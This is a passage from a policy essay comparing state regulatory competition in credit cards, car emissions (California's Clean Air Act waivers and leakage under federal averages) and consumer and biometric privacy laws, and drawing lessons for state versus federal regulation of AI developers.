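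Credit card deregulation comes closer to a pure race to the bottom than anything in corporate law. South Dakota and Delaware relaxed their rules to attract banks, the banks moved, and other states gave up rules they had chosen for themselves. But inflation would have forced many states to raise a 12% cap in 1980 even without competition, because lenders would otherwise have stopped lending. The caps also may not have served borrowers well. Christopher Knittel and Victor Stango found in *Price Ceilings as Focal Points for Tacit Collusion* (2003) that some banks in the early 1980s tacitly colluded by all charging the legal maximum.

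The correction eventually came from Congress, which restricted late fees and sudden rate increases nationwide in the CARD Act of 2009, 31 years after *Marquette*. In *Regulating Consumer Financial Products* (2015), Sumit Agarwal and colleagues estimated that the act saved cardholders $11.9 billion a year, and they found no sign that banks had made up the loss by raising interest rates or lending less. If that is right, competition among banks had left cardholders paying billions of dollars a year that regulation could save them, and no state could have achieved those savings alone.

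### Which AI duties follow the charter

State AI statutes mostly apply when a system's users, the people it makes decisions about, or the regulated activity are in the state, so a developer cannot escape them by incorporating in Nevada. But the state of incorporation does affect some duties that bear on AI, all of which concern how a company governs itself.

Directors of a Delaware company must make a good-faith effort to monitor its most serious risks. In 2019, the Delaware Supreme Court applied this duty to an ice cream maker whose board had no system for monitoring food safety before a deadly listeria outbreak. By the same reasoning, shareholders of an AI developer might sue directors who ignored warnings that a model was dangerous. The people the model harmed could not bring that claim, and any damages would go to the company. The threat of a suit still gives a board a reason to pay attention,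 but a company can weaken that threat by reincorporating in another state. At SpaceX, which now owns xAI, a shareholder would need a $53 billion stake to bring such a suit.

A company's charter can also commit it to a purpose other than profit. Anthropic and OpenAI both chose to be Delaware public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public benefit. Only shareholders with substantial holdings can sue to enforce that balance.

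OpenAI's case also gave Delaware unusual influence over an AI developer. OpenAI began as a Delaware nonprofit headquartered in San Francisco, and when it restructured its business in October 2025, it needed both states' attorneys general not to object. The attorneys general obtained conditions, including that directors consider only the company's mission when deciding questions of safety and security. Delaware's power came from the charter, but OpenAI could not have avoided the conditions by reincorporating in Texas, because California had power over the charity's assets and operations in the state.

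AI companies could choose their regulator much more freely if Congress did for AI what the National Bank Act does for interest rates. A developer could then serve users in every state while following only its home state's AI rules. No state can create this arrangement by itself. South Dakota's repeal of its interest rate cap affected Minnesotans only because federal law stopped Minnesota from applying its own cap. Without a similar federal law for AI, California can keep protecting Californians whatever Nevada does.

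Supporters of a home-state rule could fairly say that it would spare developers from complying with dozens of statutes, and that a state might build expertise, as Delaware's business courts have. But Winter expected competition among states to produce good corporate law because investors can pay less for shares in a company with a bad charter, and that check would mostly be missing for AI. A job applicant rejected by an employer's AI system did not choose the system and does not pay for it, so the applicant cannot respond to a bad law by paying less. Most people in that position would also live outside the developer's home state, so its legislators would not need their votes.

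A state that wanted to attract AI developers under such a law would probably offer lenient rules in exchange for jobs and data centers, much as South Dakota and Delaware did with the banks. It would gain less from fees, since forty developers each paying Delaware's $250,000 maximum would bring in only $10 million a year.

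## Car emissions and California's separate standard

California's emission standards apply to new cars sold in the state, wherever the carmaker has its charter or its factories. A carmaker therefore cannot avoid them by relocating, as Citibank avoided New York's interest caps by moving its card business to South Dakota. California's influence over cars also depends on an unusual federal statute that bars other states from writing their own standards but lets them adopt California's.

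### The waiver and the copying rule

Section 209 of the Clean Air Act bars states from setting emission standards for new cars, but it requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to waive that bar for any state that had adopted its own standards before March 30, 1966. Only California had done so. California must first determine that its standards, taken together, protect public health and welfare at least as well as the federal ones. EPA can refuse the waiver only if it finds that this determination is arbitrary, that California does not need its own standards to meet "compelling and extraordinary conditions", or that the standards conflict with the part of the act governing federal standards, which requires giving carmakers enough time to comply.

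In practice, EPA has nearly always granted California's waiver requests. According to the Congressional Research Service's *California and the Clean Air Act (CAA) Waiver* (2025), California has made more than 100 requests since 1967. EPA refused one, in 2008, and withdrew one waiver, in 2019.

Section 177, which Congress added in 1977, lets other states adopt California's standards without asking EPA. The state's standards must be identical to California's, the state needs a federally approved plan for cleaning up its air, and carmakers must get at least two years' notice. In 1990 Congress also barred these states from doing anything that would force carmakers to build a "third vehicle", different from both the federal car and the California one. A carmaker therefore never has to design for more than two standards, however many states take part.

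By April 2025, seventeen states and the District of Columbia had adopted at least some of California's standards. The Congressional Research Service reports that they and California together accounted for 39.7% of new light-duty vehicle registrations. *States that have Adopted California's Vehicle Standards under Section 177* (California Air Resources Board, 2021) lists California with 11.0% of sales, New York with 6.1% and Pennsylvania with 3.9%. New York joined beginning with the 1993 model year. Pennsylvania adopted California's emission limits but not its requirement to sell zero-emission cars.

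The states that follow California's standard more than triple the market a carmaker would lose by ignoring it. They also get a rule they would have struggled to obtain alone. Vermont accounts for 0.3% of the country's new car purchases, so few companies would design a car just for it. But a carmaker that has already designed a California version can sell it in Vermont at little extra cost.

Two standards can still create more than two sets of obligations. California's greenhouse gas limits apply to the average of the cars a company sells, and buyers in a rural state may choose more pickups than buyers in Los Angeles, so a carmaker selling the same models could meet the average in California and miss it in Vermont. Opponents of California's first greenhouse gas waiver called this a "patchwork". EPA addressed the objection but granted the waiver in 2009. California later let carmakers pool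 their sales across the states that used its rule.

### Why carmakers came to favor a federal law

California began regulating cars well before Congress did. A 1959 law required the state's public health department to set air quality standards and the vehicle controls needed to meet them. In 1964 the state approved exhaust devices from several independent suppliers, which triggered a requirement for exhaust controls on 1966 models. Carmakers had insisted they could not be ready before the 1967 models, but faced with having to buy other companies' devices, they met the earlier date with their own equipment.

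In *Toward a Theory of Statutory Evolution* (1985), E. Donald Elliott, Bruce Ackerman and John Millian asked why Congress passed its first laws on car pollution in 1965 and 1967, before environmentalists had much of a lobby in Washington. They argued that environmentalists did not need one, because they could win in a few states. Once they had won in California and other states were considering their own standards, carmakers could no longer hope to avoid regulation. They had to choose between one federal standard and a growing number of state ones, so they dropped their opposition to a federal law, which they could expect to influence more easily than many state laws.

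The 1965 law left state standards in place, and the first federal limits, for 1968 models, essentially copied California's. Carmakers then asked Congress to preempt the states. According to the Congressional Research Service, early discussions of the 1967 bill favored preempting all fifty states, until California's delegation negotiated an exception. Representative John Moss argued that the state offered "a unique laboratory" for pollution controls that the whole country could later use.

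Carmakers had asked for a single national rule when they expected a mild one, but within three years the national rule was severe. In 1970 Congress ordered a 90% cut in hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide from cars by 1975 and a similar cut in nitrogen oxides by 1976, as a federal appeals court recounted in *Ford Motor Company v. Environmental Protection Agency*. Congress and EPA later postponed the deadlines several times.

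Johnston (2014), in *A Positive Political Economic Theory of Environmental Federalization*, gives a different account of why environmental law became federal. On this theory, older industrial states were already moving to regulate air and water pollution, and they wanted federal minimums so that less developed states could not attract industry with laxer rules. That explanation suits factories better than cars, since a limit on new cars gives carmakers no reason to move their assembly lines. For cars, Elliott and colleagues more convincingly trace the pressure for a national rule to strict states rather than lax ones.

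### A California rule that became national

In 2002 California passed the first state law requiring cuts in greenhouse gases from new cars. In 2004 the state's air board wrote the limits, which were to apply from the 2009 model year. They became known as the Pavley standards, after the legislator who sponsored the law.

Carmakers sued in several states, arguing that a limit on greenhouse gases per mile was in effect a fuel-economy standard, which only the federal government may set. Two federal district courts had rejected that argument by early 2009 and appeals were pending, according to the Congressional Research Service's *California’s Waiver Request Under the Clean Air Act to Control Greenhouse Gases* (2009). But California could not enforce its limits without a waiver, and EPA had refused one in 2008. The agency reasoned that because climate change affects the whole world, California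 had no extraordinary conditions of its own that required a separate standard.

California asked EPA to reconsider its request for a waiver on January 21, 2009, the day after President Obama took office. By May the administration, the state and the carmakers had a deal. The federal government would set national greenhouse gas limits for 2012 to 2016 models, California would treat cars that met them as meeting its own limits, and the carmakers would drop their lawsuits. EPA granted the waiver that summer. The federal limits reached an average of 250 grams of carbon dioxide per mile for 2016 models. They largely mirrored the Pavley standards, according to Reichmuth (2026) in *Why the EPA Is Attacking California's Clean Car Standards (Again)*, written for the Union of Concerned Scientists.

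The Pavley standards reached the other states through a federal rule, not because carmakers found it cheapest to build every car to California's limits, as the firm does in the starting case of the earlier model. For decades many carmakers had sold one version of a car in California and a "49-state" version elsewhere. California helped keep the two markets separate by refusing, with some exceptions, to register federal-version cars with fewer than 7,500 miles on them. Electric cars later followed a similar pattern. Fiat sold its electric 500e only in California and Oregon, and its chief executive said in 2014 that the company lost $14,000 on each one.

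In 2019, when the first Trump administration was weakening the federal limits, Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen promised California they would cut emissions by about 3.7% a year across all their US sales. General Motors, Toyota and Fiat Chrysler took the federal government's side in court. Vogel expected companies that had paid to meet a strict standard to want their competitors to pay too, and in this case the industry split roughly in half.

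### When a strict state lets carmakers sell dirtier cars elsewhere

A strict state can pull the rest of the country in the wrong direction if federal law sets an average for the whole country. Federal fuel-economy rules require each carmaker's national sales to reach an average, known as CAFE (corporate average fuel economy). A state greenhouse gas limit regulates almost the same thing. In a handout from 2009, Goulder, Jacobsen and van Benthem set out the relationship:

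greenhouse gases per mile = greenhouse gases per gallon × gallons per mile

A gallon of gasoline releases about the same amount of carbon dioxide in any engine, so a carmaker can meet the state limit mainly by improving fuel economy. Those improvements also count toward its federal average.

Suppose a carmaker sells 100 cars, 40 in strict states and 60 elsewhere, and federal law allows a national average of 300 grams per mile. At first its cars average 300 everywhere. Then the strict states impose a limit of 270.

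| | Cars sold | Average before | Average after | Change in total grams per mile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict states | 40 | 300 | 270 | −1,200 |
| Other states | 60 | 300 | 320 | +1,200 |
| Whole country | 100 | 300 | 300 | 0 |

The carmaker still meets the federal rule if its cars in the other states average 320, because 40 × 270 plus 60 × 320 is still 30,000. Big vehicles that burn a lot of fuel are often the most profitable, so the carmaker has a reason to let the average rise that far. If it does, the strict states pay for cleaner cars but national emissions from new cars do not fall. Economists call this kind of offset "leakage". If demand in the other states raises their average only to 315, emissions there rise by 900 while emissions in the strict states fall by 1,200, so leakage is 75%.

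*Unintended Consequences from Nested State & Federal Regulations* (Goulder, Jacobsen and van Benthem, 2009) estimates leakage under the Pavley standards by simulating the American car market over several years. In the model, carmakers set prices and fuel economy to maximize profit within the rules, and households in states with and without the stricter rules choose among new and used cars. The three economists compared simulations with and without Pavley limits in the fourteen states that planned to adopt them, and found that leakage would offset 70% to 80% of the emissions reductions from new cars in those states.

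Leakage came from used cars as well as from new cars sold elsewhere. Stricter limits make new cars more expensive or less attractive, so some people keep an old car longer or buy a used one. The model also included the possibility that California's rules would lead to inventions that made cars cleaner everywhere. In an earlier version of the study, Goulder and colleagues found that this reduced leakage only slightly, because under a binding national average, a more efficient engine also lets a carmaker sell a heavier car and still comply. They estimated that the state limits would cost 72% more per gallon of gasoline saved than an equivalent tightening of the federal standard.

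Goulder and colleagues' final version, published in 2012, took account of the 2009 deal. Once the national standard had risen to match California's, limits in the strict states no longer allowed carmakers to sell dirtier cars elsewhere, and Goulder and colleagues estimated that the deal had avoided leakage of 74%. They expected 65% leakage from the next round of state limits if the federal government did not match those too. Counting the leakage roughly doubled the cost of each ton of emissions avoided. The increase was smaller than the lost benefit alone would imply, presumably because carmakers save some money in the other states by selling the cars they would rather sell.

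These figures come from a simulation, and because of the deal, nobody could observe the first round of leakage that the simulation predicted. The result also depends on the federal average being a real constraint, since a carmaker that comfortably beats the federal standard has no use for extra room. Goulder and Stavins (2011) examined California's second round of Pavley limits alongside the federal standard. In a companion working paper, they conclude that the problem usually disappears when federal law does not let companies average across states, because a cut in California's emissions would then not permit an increase in another state, such as Ohio.

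### Whether states relax enforcement when their neighbors do

Car standards offer little evidence on whether states undercut each other, because section 209 keeps states other than California from writing their own. Factories and mines offer more evidence. Federal law sets minimum standards for them, but states do most of the inspecting and punishing, so a state that wants to attract industry can enforce less. Revesz argued that a state has no good reason to weaken enforcement once the harm exceeds the gain, and political scientists have tested whether states do so anyway.

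In *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement* (2007), David Konisky compared how actively states enforced federal air, water and hazardous-waste rules each year from 1985 to 2000. He found that a state's effort moved with that of the states it competed with for investment, even after controlling for factors such as its economy and politics. In a race to the bottom, states would respond only when stricter enforcement put them at a disadvantage. Ohio would ease off if it inspected its factories more than Indiana did and Indiana eased off, but it would have no competitive reason to react if it already inspected less and Indiana began inspecting more. Konisky instead found that states responded to their competitors whether or not they were at a disadvantage, so stricter enforcement could spread as well as laxer enforcement.

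Neal Woods's *Interstate Competition and Environmental Regulation* (2006) did find the asymmetry in a narrower field, state enforcement of the federal law on surface coal mining. States adjusted their enforcement toward their competitors' only when their own was stricter, as a race to the bottom predicts. Coal may be more vulnerable to such a race because mines in different states sell much the same product, and a company with mines in several states can expand in whichever is cheapest.

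Konisky covered more kinds of pollution, and his findings suggest that a general race to the bottom is unlikely. The interaction he found may have causes other than competition, since neighboring states often answer to the same EPA regional office and their officials learn from one another. Both studies concern enforcement above a federal minimum, which limited how lax any state could be. States that host AI data centers or test self-driving cars may have no comparable minimum.

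### Congress cancels the waivers

In December 2024, the EPA granted California a waiver to enforce its Advanced Clean Cars II rule, which would have ended sales of new gasoline-only cars in the state by 2035 (EPA, 2024). The incoming Republican Congress moved to cancel the waiver under the Congressional Review Act, which lets Congress cancel a recent federal regulation with a simple majority in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes. The Senate parliamentarian had advised that a waiver was not a regulation and so did not qualify, but Republicans went ahead. On June 12, 2025, President Trump signed resolutions canceling that waiver and two others for trucks.

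Toyota, General Motors and other carmakers had lobbied for the repeal. They had a much stronger reason than in 2009, when they could meet California's limits by improving their gasoline cars. This rule would have made them sell a rising share of electric cars whether or not enough people wanted to buy them. In the earlier model's terms, the cost of compliance had risen several times over, but carmakers would have lost up to two-fifths of their sales by leaving California and the states that follow its standard. They instead asked Congress to remove the rule, an option the model leaves out.

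California sued to overturn the repeal, and the case was still pending in November 2026. The state also adopted emergency rules as a fallback. According to Reichmuth, California's air board said it would keep enforcing its limits on smog-forming pollution and greenhouse gases at their 2025 levels, but it did not try to extend the older requirement that about 8% of new cars be electric.

The fallback became more important in February 2026, when EPA revoked all federal limits on greenhouse gases from cars. That left California's older standards, which the follower states also use, as the only such limits in the country. In March, the Justice Department sued to stop California from enforcing them. On June 12, 2026, EPA sent Congress four older waivers to cancel, including the 2009 waiver for the Pavley standards. *EPA sends more California waivers to the GOP buzzsaw* (Guillén, 2026) explains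 that previous administrations had never submitted these waivers to Congress as rules, so EPA could open the period for a simple-majority repeal years after granting them.

On September 2, federal judge Beryl Howell stopped this second attempt with a preliminary injunction ordering EPA to restore the situation that existed before June (Shepardson, 2026, *US judge bars EPA effort to send California vehicle emissions rules*). EPA had reclassified the waivers as rules for Congress's purposes while denying that this had any other legal consequence, which Howell called "Orwellian doublethink". The administration appealed on September 15 (Shepardson, 2026, *Trump administration appeals ruling blocking EPA from sending California auto emissions rules*). Senate Republican leaders asked the appeals court to overturn the ruling in November, but by then the Senate had effectively run out of time to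 vote (Shepardson, 2026, *Republicans ask appeals court to overturn California EPA waiver ruling*).

After the 2025 repeal, carmakers kept certifying cars in California but pulled back from electric ones. In November 2025 their trade group, Auto Innovators (2025), wrote to the state's air board about how companies should certify cars under the fallback rules, and noted that these rules did not extend the requirement to sell zero-emission cars. The following month Ford announced charges of $19.5 billion as it canceled several electric models. The repeal was one reason, but Congress had also ended the $7,500 federal tax credit for buyers of electric cars, and demand had been weaker than expected. By July 2026, according to Reichmuth, carmakers were already meeting the limits that California still enforced, so those limits may be costing them little.

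The federal rollback has probably also shrunk the leakage problem. In July 2025 Congress cut the penalty for missing the national fuel-economy average to zero, so carmakers no longer need cleaner sales in California to offset sales of heavier trucks in Texas. California's rules therefore do more good at the margin than they did under a binding federal average, although the country as a whole has weaker rules.

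### How AI law differs

No federal statute limits AI developers to two sets of rules. A state that likes California's chatbot law can copy it, improve it or write something incompatible, and most have made some changes. Congress could do for AI what it did for cars, letting one state set its own standard and the others adopt it only word for word. Developers would have fewer laws to read. But Congress chose California for cars because it was the only state with standards in early 1966, and a similar choice today would keep one state's legislature in charge of a technology that changes much faster than the car.

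California's AI laws are harder to cancel than its car standards because they need no federal permission. Congress could remove the 2025 waivers by simple majority only because California's authority depended on an EPA decision that Republicans could treat as a regulation. The state's AI statutes rest on its ordinary power to legislate, so Congress would normally need to pass a new law, with 60 votes in the Senate, to displace them. A court could also find them invalid on other grounds.

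AI law also has no national average standard that would produce the kind of leakage Goulder and colleagues described. If California makes a developer test a model for dangerous abilities, no federal rule allows the developer to test less for users in Ohio. Congress could accidentally create the problem. Suppose it capped a chatbot's harmful answers at an average of 20 per million across all users, and California, with an eighth of those users, required 10. The company could let the rate elsewhere rise to about 21.4 and still meet the federal cap. A federal cap that applied separately in each state would avoid this.

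The leakage through used cars has a closer equivalent in AI. If a state's rules make new AI products more expensive or more restrictive, some people may keep using an older model, or download one with public weights and run it themselves. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens. It could weaken a strict rule even in the state that passed it, and it would matter most for chatbots, which are easy to replace.

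AI developers that now want Congress to preempt state laws are in much the same position as carmakers in the mid-1960s. A few states have strict rules, more may follow, and the developers expect a milder rule from Congress. The carmakers got a federal law, but it did not bind later Congresses, and in 1970 Congress set standards far stricter than anything California had been enforcing when the carmakers first asked for federal legislation.

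## Consumer privacy laws in California, Virginia and the states that followed

Congress requires states that adopt California's car standards to copy them word for word. It has set no such condition for consumer privacy, so a state can copy California's law, copy a weaker one or write its own. California passed the first comprehensive state privacy law in 2018, and 24 states had one by June 2026, according to Byte Back (2026), a privacy law blog. Most of the others based theirs on Virginia's 2021 law, which companies find much less burdensome. Companies could still have spread California's rules themselves by giving all Americans the rights that California requires for Californians.

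State consumer privacy laws already cover some uses of AI. *Technology Federalism* (Kohler, 2025) found that most of these laws regulate automated decisions or profiling, the use of personal data to predict things about a person, such as whether they will repay a loan.

### What California and Virginia require

California's law began as a ballot initiative. Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco property developer, had gathered enough signatures to put a privacy measure to the voters in November 2018. Legislators and companies didn't want it on the ballot, partly because a law passed by initiative is hard to amend. In June 2018 the legislature passed a somewhat milder bill, the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), and Mactaggart withdrew the initiative.

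The CCPA lets Californians find out what data a business holds about them, have it deleted, and stop the business from selling it. It applies to companies that do business in California and are large enough or trade in enough personal data, wherever they are based. In 2020 voters approved a second initiative, which extended the opt-out to "sharing" data for targeted advertising and created a dedicated regulator, the California Privacy Protection Agency. The initiative also lets the legislature amend the law only in ways that further its purpose, so legislators could not easily weaken it to please companies.

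| | California, as amended in 2020 | Virginia, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| What people can opt out of | Sale for money or anything else of value, and sharing for targeted advertising | Sale for money, targeted advertising, and profiling behind major decisions |
| How they opt out | A link with prescribed wording, or a browser signal | A method the company chooses |
| Sensitive data, such as health | Companies must limit its use on request | Companies need consent first |
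| Employees and job applicants | Covered | Not covered |
| Lawsuits by individuals | Only for certain data breaches | None |
| Enforcement | Attorney general and the privacy agency | Attorney general, after giving 30 days to fix the problem |
| Rulemaking | The agency writes binding rules | Nobody has power to write rules |

Virginia's law is stronger than California's on some points. It requires consent before a company uses sensitive data, and the statute itself lets people opt out of profiling. California left the rules on automated decisions to a state agency, which finished them only in 2025. The two laws also differ less on private lawsuits than people arguing about them suggest. A Californian can sue for $100 to $750 over a data breach, but can't sue over a company's refusal to stop selling data.

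The power to write rules has mattered more. Global Privacy Control is a browser setting that sends every website a signal not to sell the visitor's data. California's attorney general announced that companies had to treat this signal as a valid opt-out, then brought cases against those that ignored it, as *Two Steps Forward and One Step Back* (2023) recounts. The cosmetics chain Sephora paid $1.2 million in 2022 to settle one of these cases. Virginia's attorney general could not have added such a duty without a new statute.

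### How Virginia's version spread

Reuters reported in *Amazon wages secret war on Americans' privacy, documents show* (2021) that Amazon had drafted the Virginia bill and raised its political donations in the state tenfold over four years. Much of the bill's structure came from a Washington State bill that Microsoft supported. The Washington bill failed year after year, largely because legislators could not agree on whether individuals could sue. Virginia's legislature passed a version without private lawsuits by wide margins, in a session of less than two months.

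Companies could not escape privacy laws by moving, but they could influence the wording. Early 2021 was a good time to do so because almost every state still had no privacy law. Legislators elsewhere who wanted one could now choose between California's text, which came out of a negotiation over a ballot initiative, and a shorter text that business groups would support.

Most states with comprehensive privacy laws followed Virginia's shorter model rather than California's. Nineteen states passed such laws between June 2018 and June 2024, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Anatomy of a State Comprehensive Privacy Law Report* (2025). Byte Back's list also includes Florida, whose law mostly covers companies with over $1 billion in revenue. No state passed one in 2025, but Oklahoma, Alabama, Louisiana and Vermont did in the first half of 2026. These four laws largely follow the same consensus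 framework, according to Venable's *2026 Mid-Year State Privacy Law Update* (2026). At most, 23 states, including Florida, have used some version of Virginia's model, while only California uses its own.

A few states passed weaker laws than Virginia's. Utah's 2022 law left out the right to correct errors, and Iowa's, passed in 2023, gives a company 90 days to fix a violation before the attorney general can act. The 2025 edition of *The State of Privacy*, from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, scored 19 state laws. It gave eight of them, including Virginia's, an F and none an A. California's got the highest grade, a B+. The two groups campaign for stricter laws and award points for the provisions they want, so a law that is far from their model gets an F even though it may still give consumers some protection.

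The clearest sign of pressure against strict laws came from Vermont. In 2024 its legislature passed a privacy bill that would have let residents sue some large companies over certain violations. Governor Phil Scott vetoed it, arguing in part that it would make Vermont a "national outlier" and more hostile to business than other states. Two years later he signed Vermont's current privacy law.

### Where states have tightened the rules

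Laws based on the Virginia model have continued to change. Nine states amended their privacy laws in 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Connecticut, for example, changed its law to cover companies that handle the data of at least 35,000 residents, down from 100,000.

Many states have moved toward California on browser opt-out signals. Most of the state laws now require companies to honor them, according to *Remarks on the Relevance of Privacy Expectations for Default Opt-out Settings* (2026), although Virginia's still does not. A 2025 California law goes further and will require browsers to offer the signal from January 2027. Browser makers would have little reason to limit it to Californians. If they include it everywhere, people in Ohio will be able to send the signal too, though no Ohio law will require websites to honor it.

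Maryland's 2024 law, which took effect in October 2025, goes further than California's. It limits companies to collecting data that is reasonably necessary for a product or service the customer has asked for, and it bans the sale of sensitive data. This gives people in Maryland some protection without their doing anything, whereas Virginia's opt-out law allows most uses of a person's data unless they object. EPIC had promoted Maryland's approach for years, and the state, which has under 2% of the country's population, adopted it while keeping most of Virginia's structure.

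The main provision states have refused to add is a right for individuals to sue. JD Supra's *On the Ninth Day of Data… State of the States* (2025) reports that none of the newly enacted laws allows such suits over general violations, and that most give companies 30 to 60 days to fix a problem before the state can act.

### Did American websites give everyone Europeans' rights?

The best evidence on what companies do comes from a European law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. It requires companies to have a legal reason for using personal data and gives people rights to see, correct and delete their data. Although the GDPR usually does not cover an American company's dealings with an American customer, Google and Facebook announced new privacy policies for users everywhere. Bradford and others took this as evidence that treating users differently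 by location costs too much.

In *Cost-Based California Effects* (2022), Frankenreiter checked whether other companies had done the same, using the privacy policies of 693 websites, collected weekly from November 2017 to October 2019. Of these, 357 were popular, mostly American sites run from outside the European Union (EU), in the version that US users saw. The other 336 were sites or versions of sites for users in Germany and the United Kingdom, which was then still in the EU.

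Privacy policies for US users grew by 17% on average between April and July 2018, compared with 60% for European users. But a longer policy doesn't necessarily give users new rights. Pinterest's American policy, for example, listed rights to delete and correct data but reserved them for European users. Measuring only the added text would have counted this as a gain for Americans.

Frankenreiter therefore had a sample of the policies scored by hand on nine GDPR requirements. By October 2018, 52 of the 150 US sites in the sample met more than half of the requirements for European users, but only 10 did for Americans. The average scores were 2.98 for Europeans and 1.23 for Americans. Fifty-eight of the sites promised Europeans more than they promised Americans, so Google and Facebook were unusual.

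Among the 70 US sites that had strengthened their policies for anyone, Frankenreiter found that larger sites were more likely to extend the new rights to Americans. The share of a site's visitors who came from Europe made no clear difference. The result for size is the opposite of what we would expect if sites treated everyone alike to avoid the cost of running two versions, as in the earlier model. A site has to build the system that separates users only once, however many users it has, so small sites should be more likely than large ones to avoid building it.

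Customers' wishes may explain more. Frankenreiter's estimates imply that a dating or adult site would extend the rights about 81% of the time, compared with 24% for an online shop with the same traffic. People have obvious reasons to care what a dating site does with their data. Frankenreiter suggests that the largest companies may have hoped to persuade American regulators that no new law was necessary. Seventy sites are too few to confirm either explanation, but if either is right, companies could withdraw the rights when their reasons changed. In April 2018 Airbnb's policy let any user ask for their data to be erased, but by January 2019 it offered this only "in certain jurisdictions".

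The study measured written promises, so it would have missed changes in how websites work. Frankenreiter cites a study by Christian Peukert and colleagues, which found that websites reduced their use of outside services after the GDPR took effect, even where the law did not apply. A company can easily limit a right to people with a European address, but it is harder to remove an advertising tool from a site's code for only some visitors. A privacy law may therefore change how websites work outside its jurisdiction without changing the rights that companies promise people there.

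### How websites apply California's opt-out

Companies might find it harder to separate Californians from other Americans than to separate Americans from Europeans, because many already run distinct European sites. To test whether companies separate Californians, researchers have visited websites from different states and looked for the link that California requires, usually labeled "Do Not Sell or Share My Personal Information".

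In *Setting the Bar Low*, Van Nortwick and Wilson (2022) found 12,222 websites with a "Do Not Sell My Personal Information" link in late 2020. About 17% hid it from visitors who appeared to be outside California. The rest showed it to everyone, which looks like strong evidence that California's rule had spread.

In *Measuring Compliance with the California Consumer Privacy Act Over Space and Time*, Tran, Mehrotra and colleagues (2024) checked 1,016 websites from five states during the first seven months of 2023, including Illinois because it had no comparable privacy law. Of the 581 sites that showed an opt-out link in at least one state, 453 (78%) showed it in all five. Only nine showed it in California alone, while 55 showed it only in California and Virginia, the two states whose laws had been in force since the start of the year. The number of sites showing the link in Colorado rose noticeably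 around July, when that state's law took effect, so some companies were clearly responding to individual states' laws.

A company that shows the link may still refuse the request. When Tran and colleagues clicked on Walmart's link from Illinois and chose Illinois as their state of residence, Walmart replied that the option was not available there and that it was "advocating for a national law". The researchers did not test how many other sites would have refused, so the 78% is best read as an upper limit on the share of sites that extended the right itself. A company saves a little work by showing everyone the same page footer, but it loses advertising revenue when it grants a request.

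Some companies did promise these rights to people outside California. Microsoft announced in November 2019 that it would honor the CCPA's core rights for all its US customers, and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, extended the law's deletion right to its users worldwide. Both wanted a reputation for privacy, and neither depended heavily on selling personal data, so they gave up less than a data broker would have by making the same promise.

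Websites can vary their tracking by location. In *RegTrack*, Prasad, Vora and colleagues (2026) loaded the same 743 popular sites from eight places around the world. Before the visitor clicked anything, sites with a consent banner contacted an average of 48.5 advertising and tracking domains when loaded from Ohio, but only 9.3 when loaded from France. The French figure rose to 33.9 once the visitor accepted all cookies, so the sites held back most of their tracking in France until they had consent.

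Even Californians often get little from opting out. In *One String to Rule Them All*, Aziz and Wilson (2026) visited 7,896 websites from California in late 2025 and opted out by browser signal, by consent banner and through the advertising industry's own system for passing on people's choices. Each method only slightly reduced the advertising material that the sites loaded. In the industry's system, websites are supposed to make available a short code that records the person's choice, but they found that 82.7% of the advertisers never received one. Some advertisers may have learned of the choice in another way, and California's law still allows companies to pass data to contractors that use it only on their behalf. But the result is hard to reconcile with widespread compliance. If companies often ignore opt-outs in California, showing the same opt-out link to people in Illinois does not by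 itself protect them.

### Illinois and the cost of private lawsuits

Illinois had no comprehensive privacy law in 2023, but it had the country's strictest law on biometric data. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 covers fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of the face, hand and eye. A private company must tell people in writing why it is collecting such data and get their written consent. Anyone whose rights under the act are violated can sue for $1,000, or for $5,000 if the company acted recklessly or on purpose. In 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court held that people can sue without showing any harm beyond the violation itself.

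At those rates, a photo app that scanned the faces of a million Illinois users without consent could owe $1 billion, even if it had earned only a few dollars from each of them. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a suit over a feature that suggested whom to tag in photos. Google paid $100 million over face grouping in Google Photos, and TikTok paid $92 million over a wider set of privacy claims. Sephora paid far less under the CCPA, $1.2 million.

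Several companies have withheld products or features from Illinois. Sony does not sell its Aibo robot dog there because the dog recognizes its owners' faces. In 2018, Google left Illinois and Texas out of a popular feature that matched selfies to paintings. Google's Nest doorbells do not offer face recognition to Illinois customers. When Amazon introduced a similar feature for its Ring doorbells in December 2025, it excluded Illinois, Texas and the city of Portland, Oregon.

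These companies all stayed in Illinois, withholding one feature and selling everything else. The earlier model treats this the same as leaving the state, but it is much cheaper. A company that would lose 12 by abandoning a state's customers might lose only 1 by switching off a doorbell feature, so even a large state cannot count on its market size to make companies offer that feature on its terms. Whether Illinois residents are better off depends on what they think of the feature. Some would like a doorbell that recognizes their children, while their neighbors may be glad that it cannot scan them as they walk past.

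The law has also had effects outside Illinois, mostly through settlements. Clearview AI built a face recognition system from billions of photos taken from the internet. The American Civil Liberties Union sued it under the Illinois act, and in a 2022 settlement Clearview agreed to stop selling access to its database to most private companies nationwide. Facebook shut down its face recognition system worldwide in November 2021, several months after a court approved its $650 million settlement. The company cited broader public concerns and unclear regulation, so the Illinois suit was probably one reason among several.

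Illinois later reduced the penalties. In February 2023 its Supreme Court ruled that a company commits a new violation each time it scans someone. The case involved the restaurant chain White Castle, whose employees scanned a finger to see their pay records and use its computers. The company estimated that it could owe $17 billion to as many as 9,500 workers. The court suggested that legislators consider the question, and in August 2024 they amended the act so that repeated scans of the same person count as a single violation. At $1,000 each, 9,500 workers would be owed $9.5 million. The amendment was a large concession to employers, but it kept the right to sue.

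Hardly any state has copied Illinois's law. Texas passed a biometric law in 2009 and Washington State in 2017, but both left enforcement to the attorney general. The nearest equivalent is a 2023 Washington law that protects health data, defined broadly enough to include biometrics, and lets individuals sue under the state's consumer protection act. Legislators in many other states have introduced bills like the Illinois one without success. Business groups cite the White Castle figure in opposing these bills.

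Texas shows that a state can impose large costs without private lawsuits. Its attorney general obtained $1.4 billion from Meta in 2024 over face recognition on Facebook, more than twice what Illinois users received, and $1.375 billion from Google in 2025 over biometrics and other privacy claims. But Texas brought no such suit against a large technology company in the first twelve years of its biometric privacy law. Private lawyers in Illinois began suing much sooner, and they did not need an attorney general willing to take the case.

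### Why Congress has not passed a privacy law

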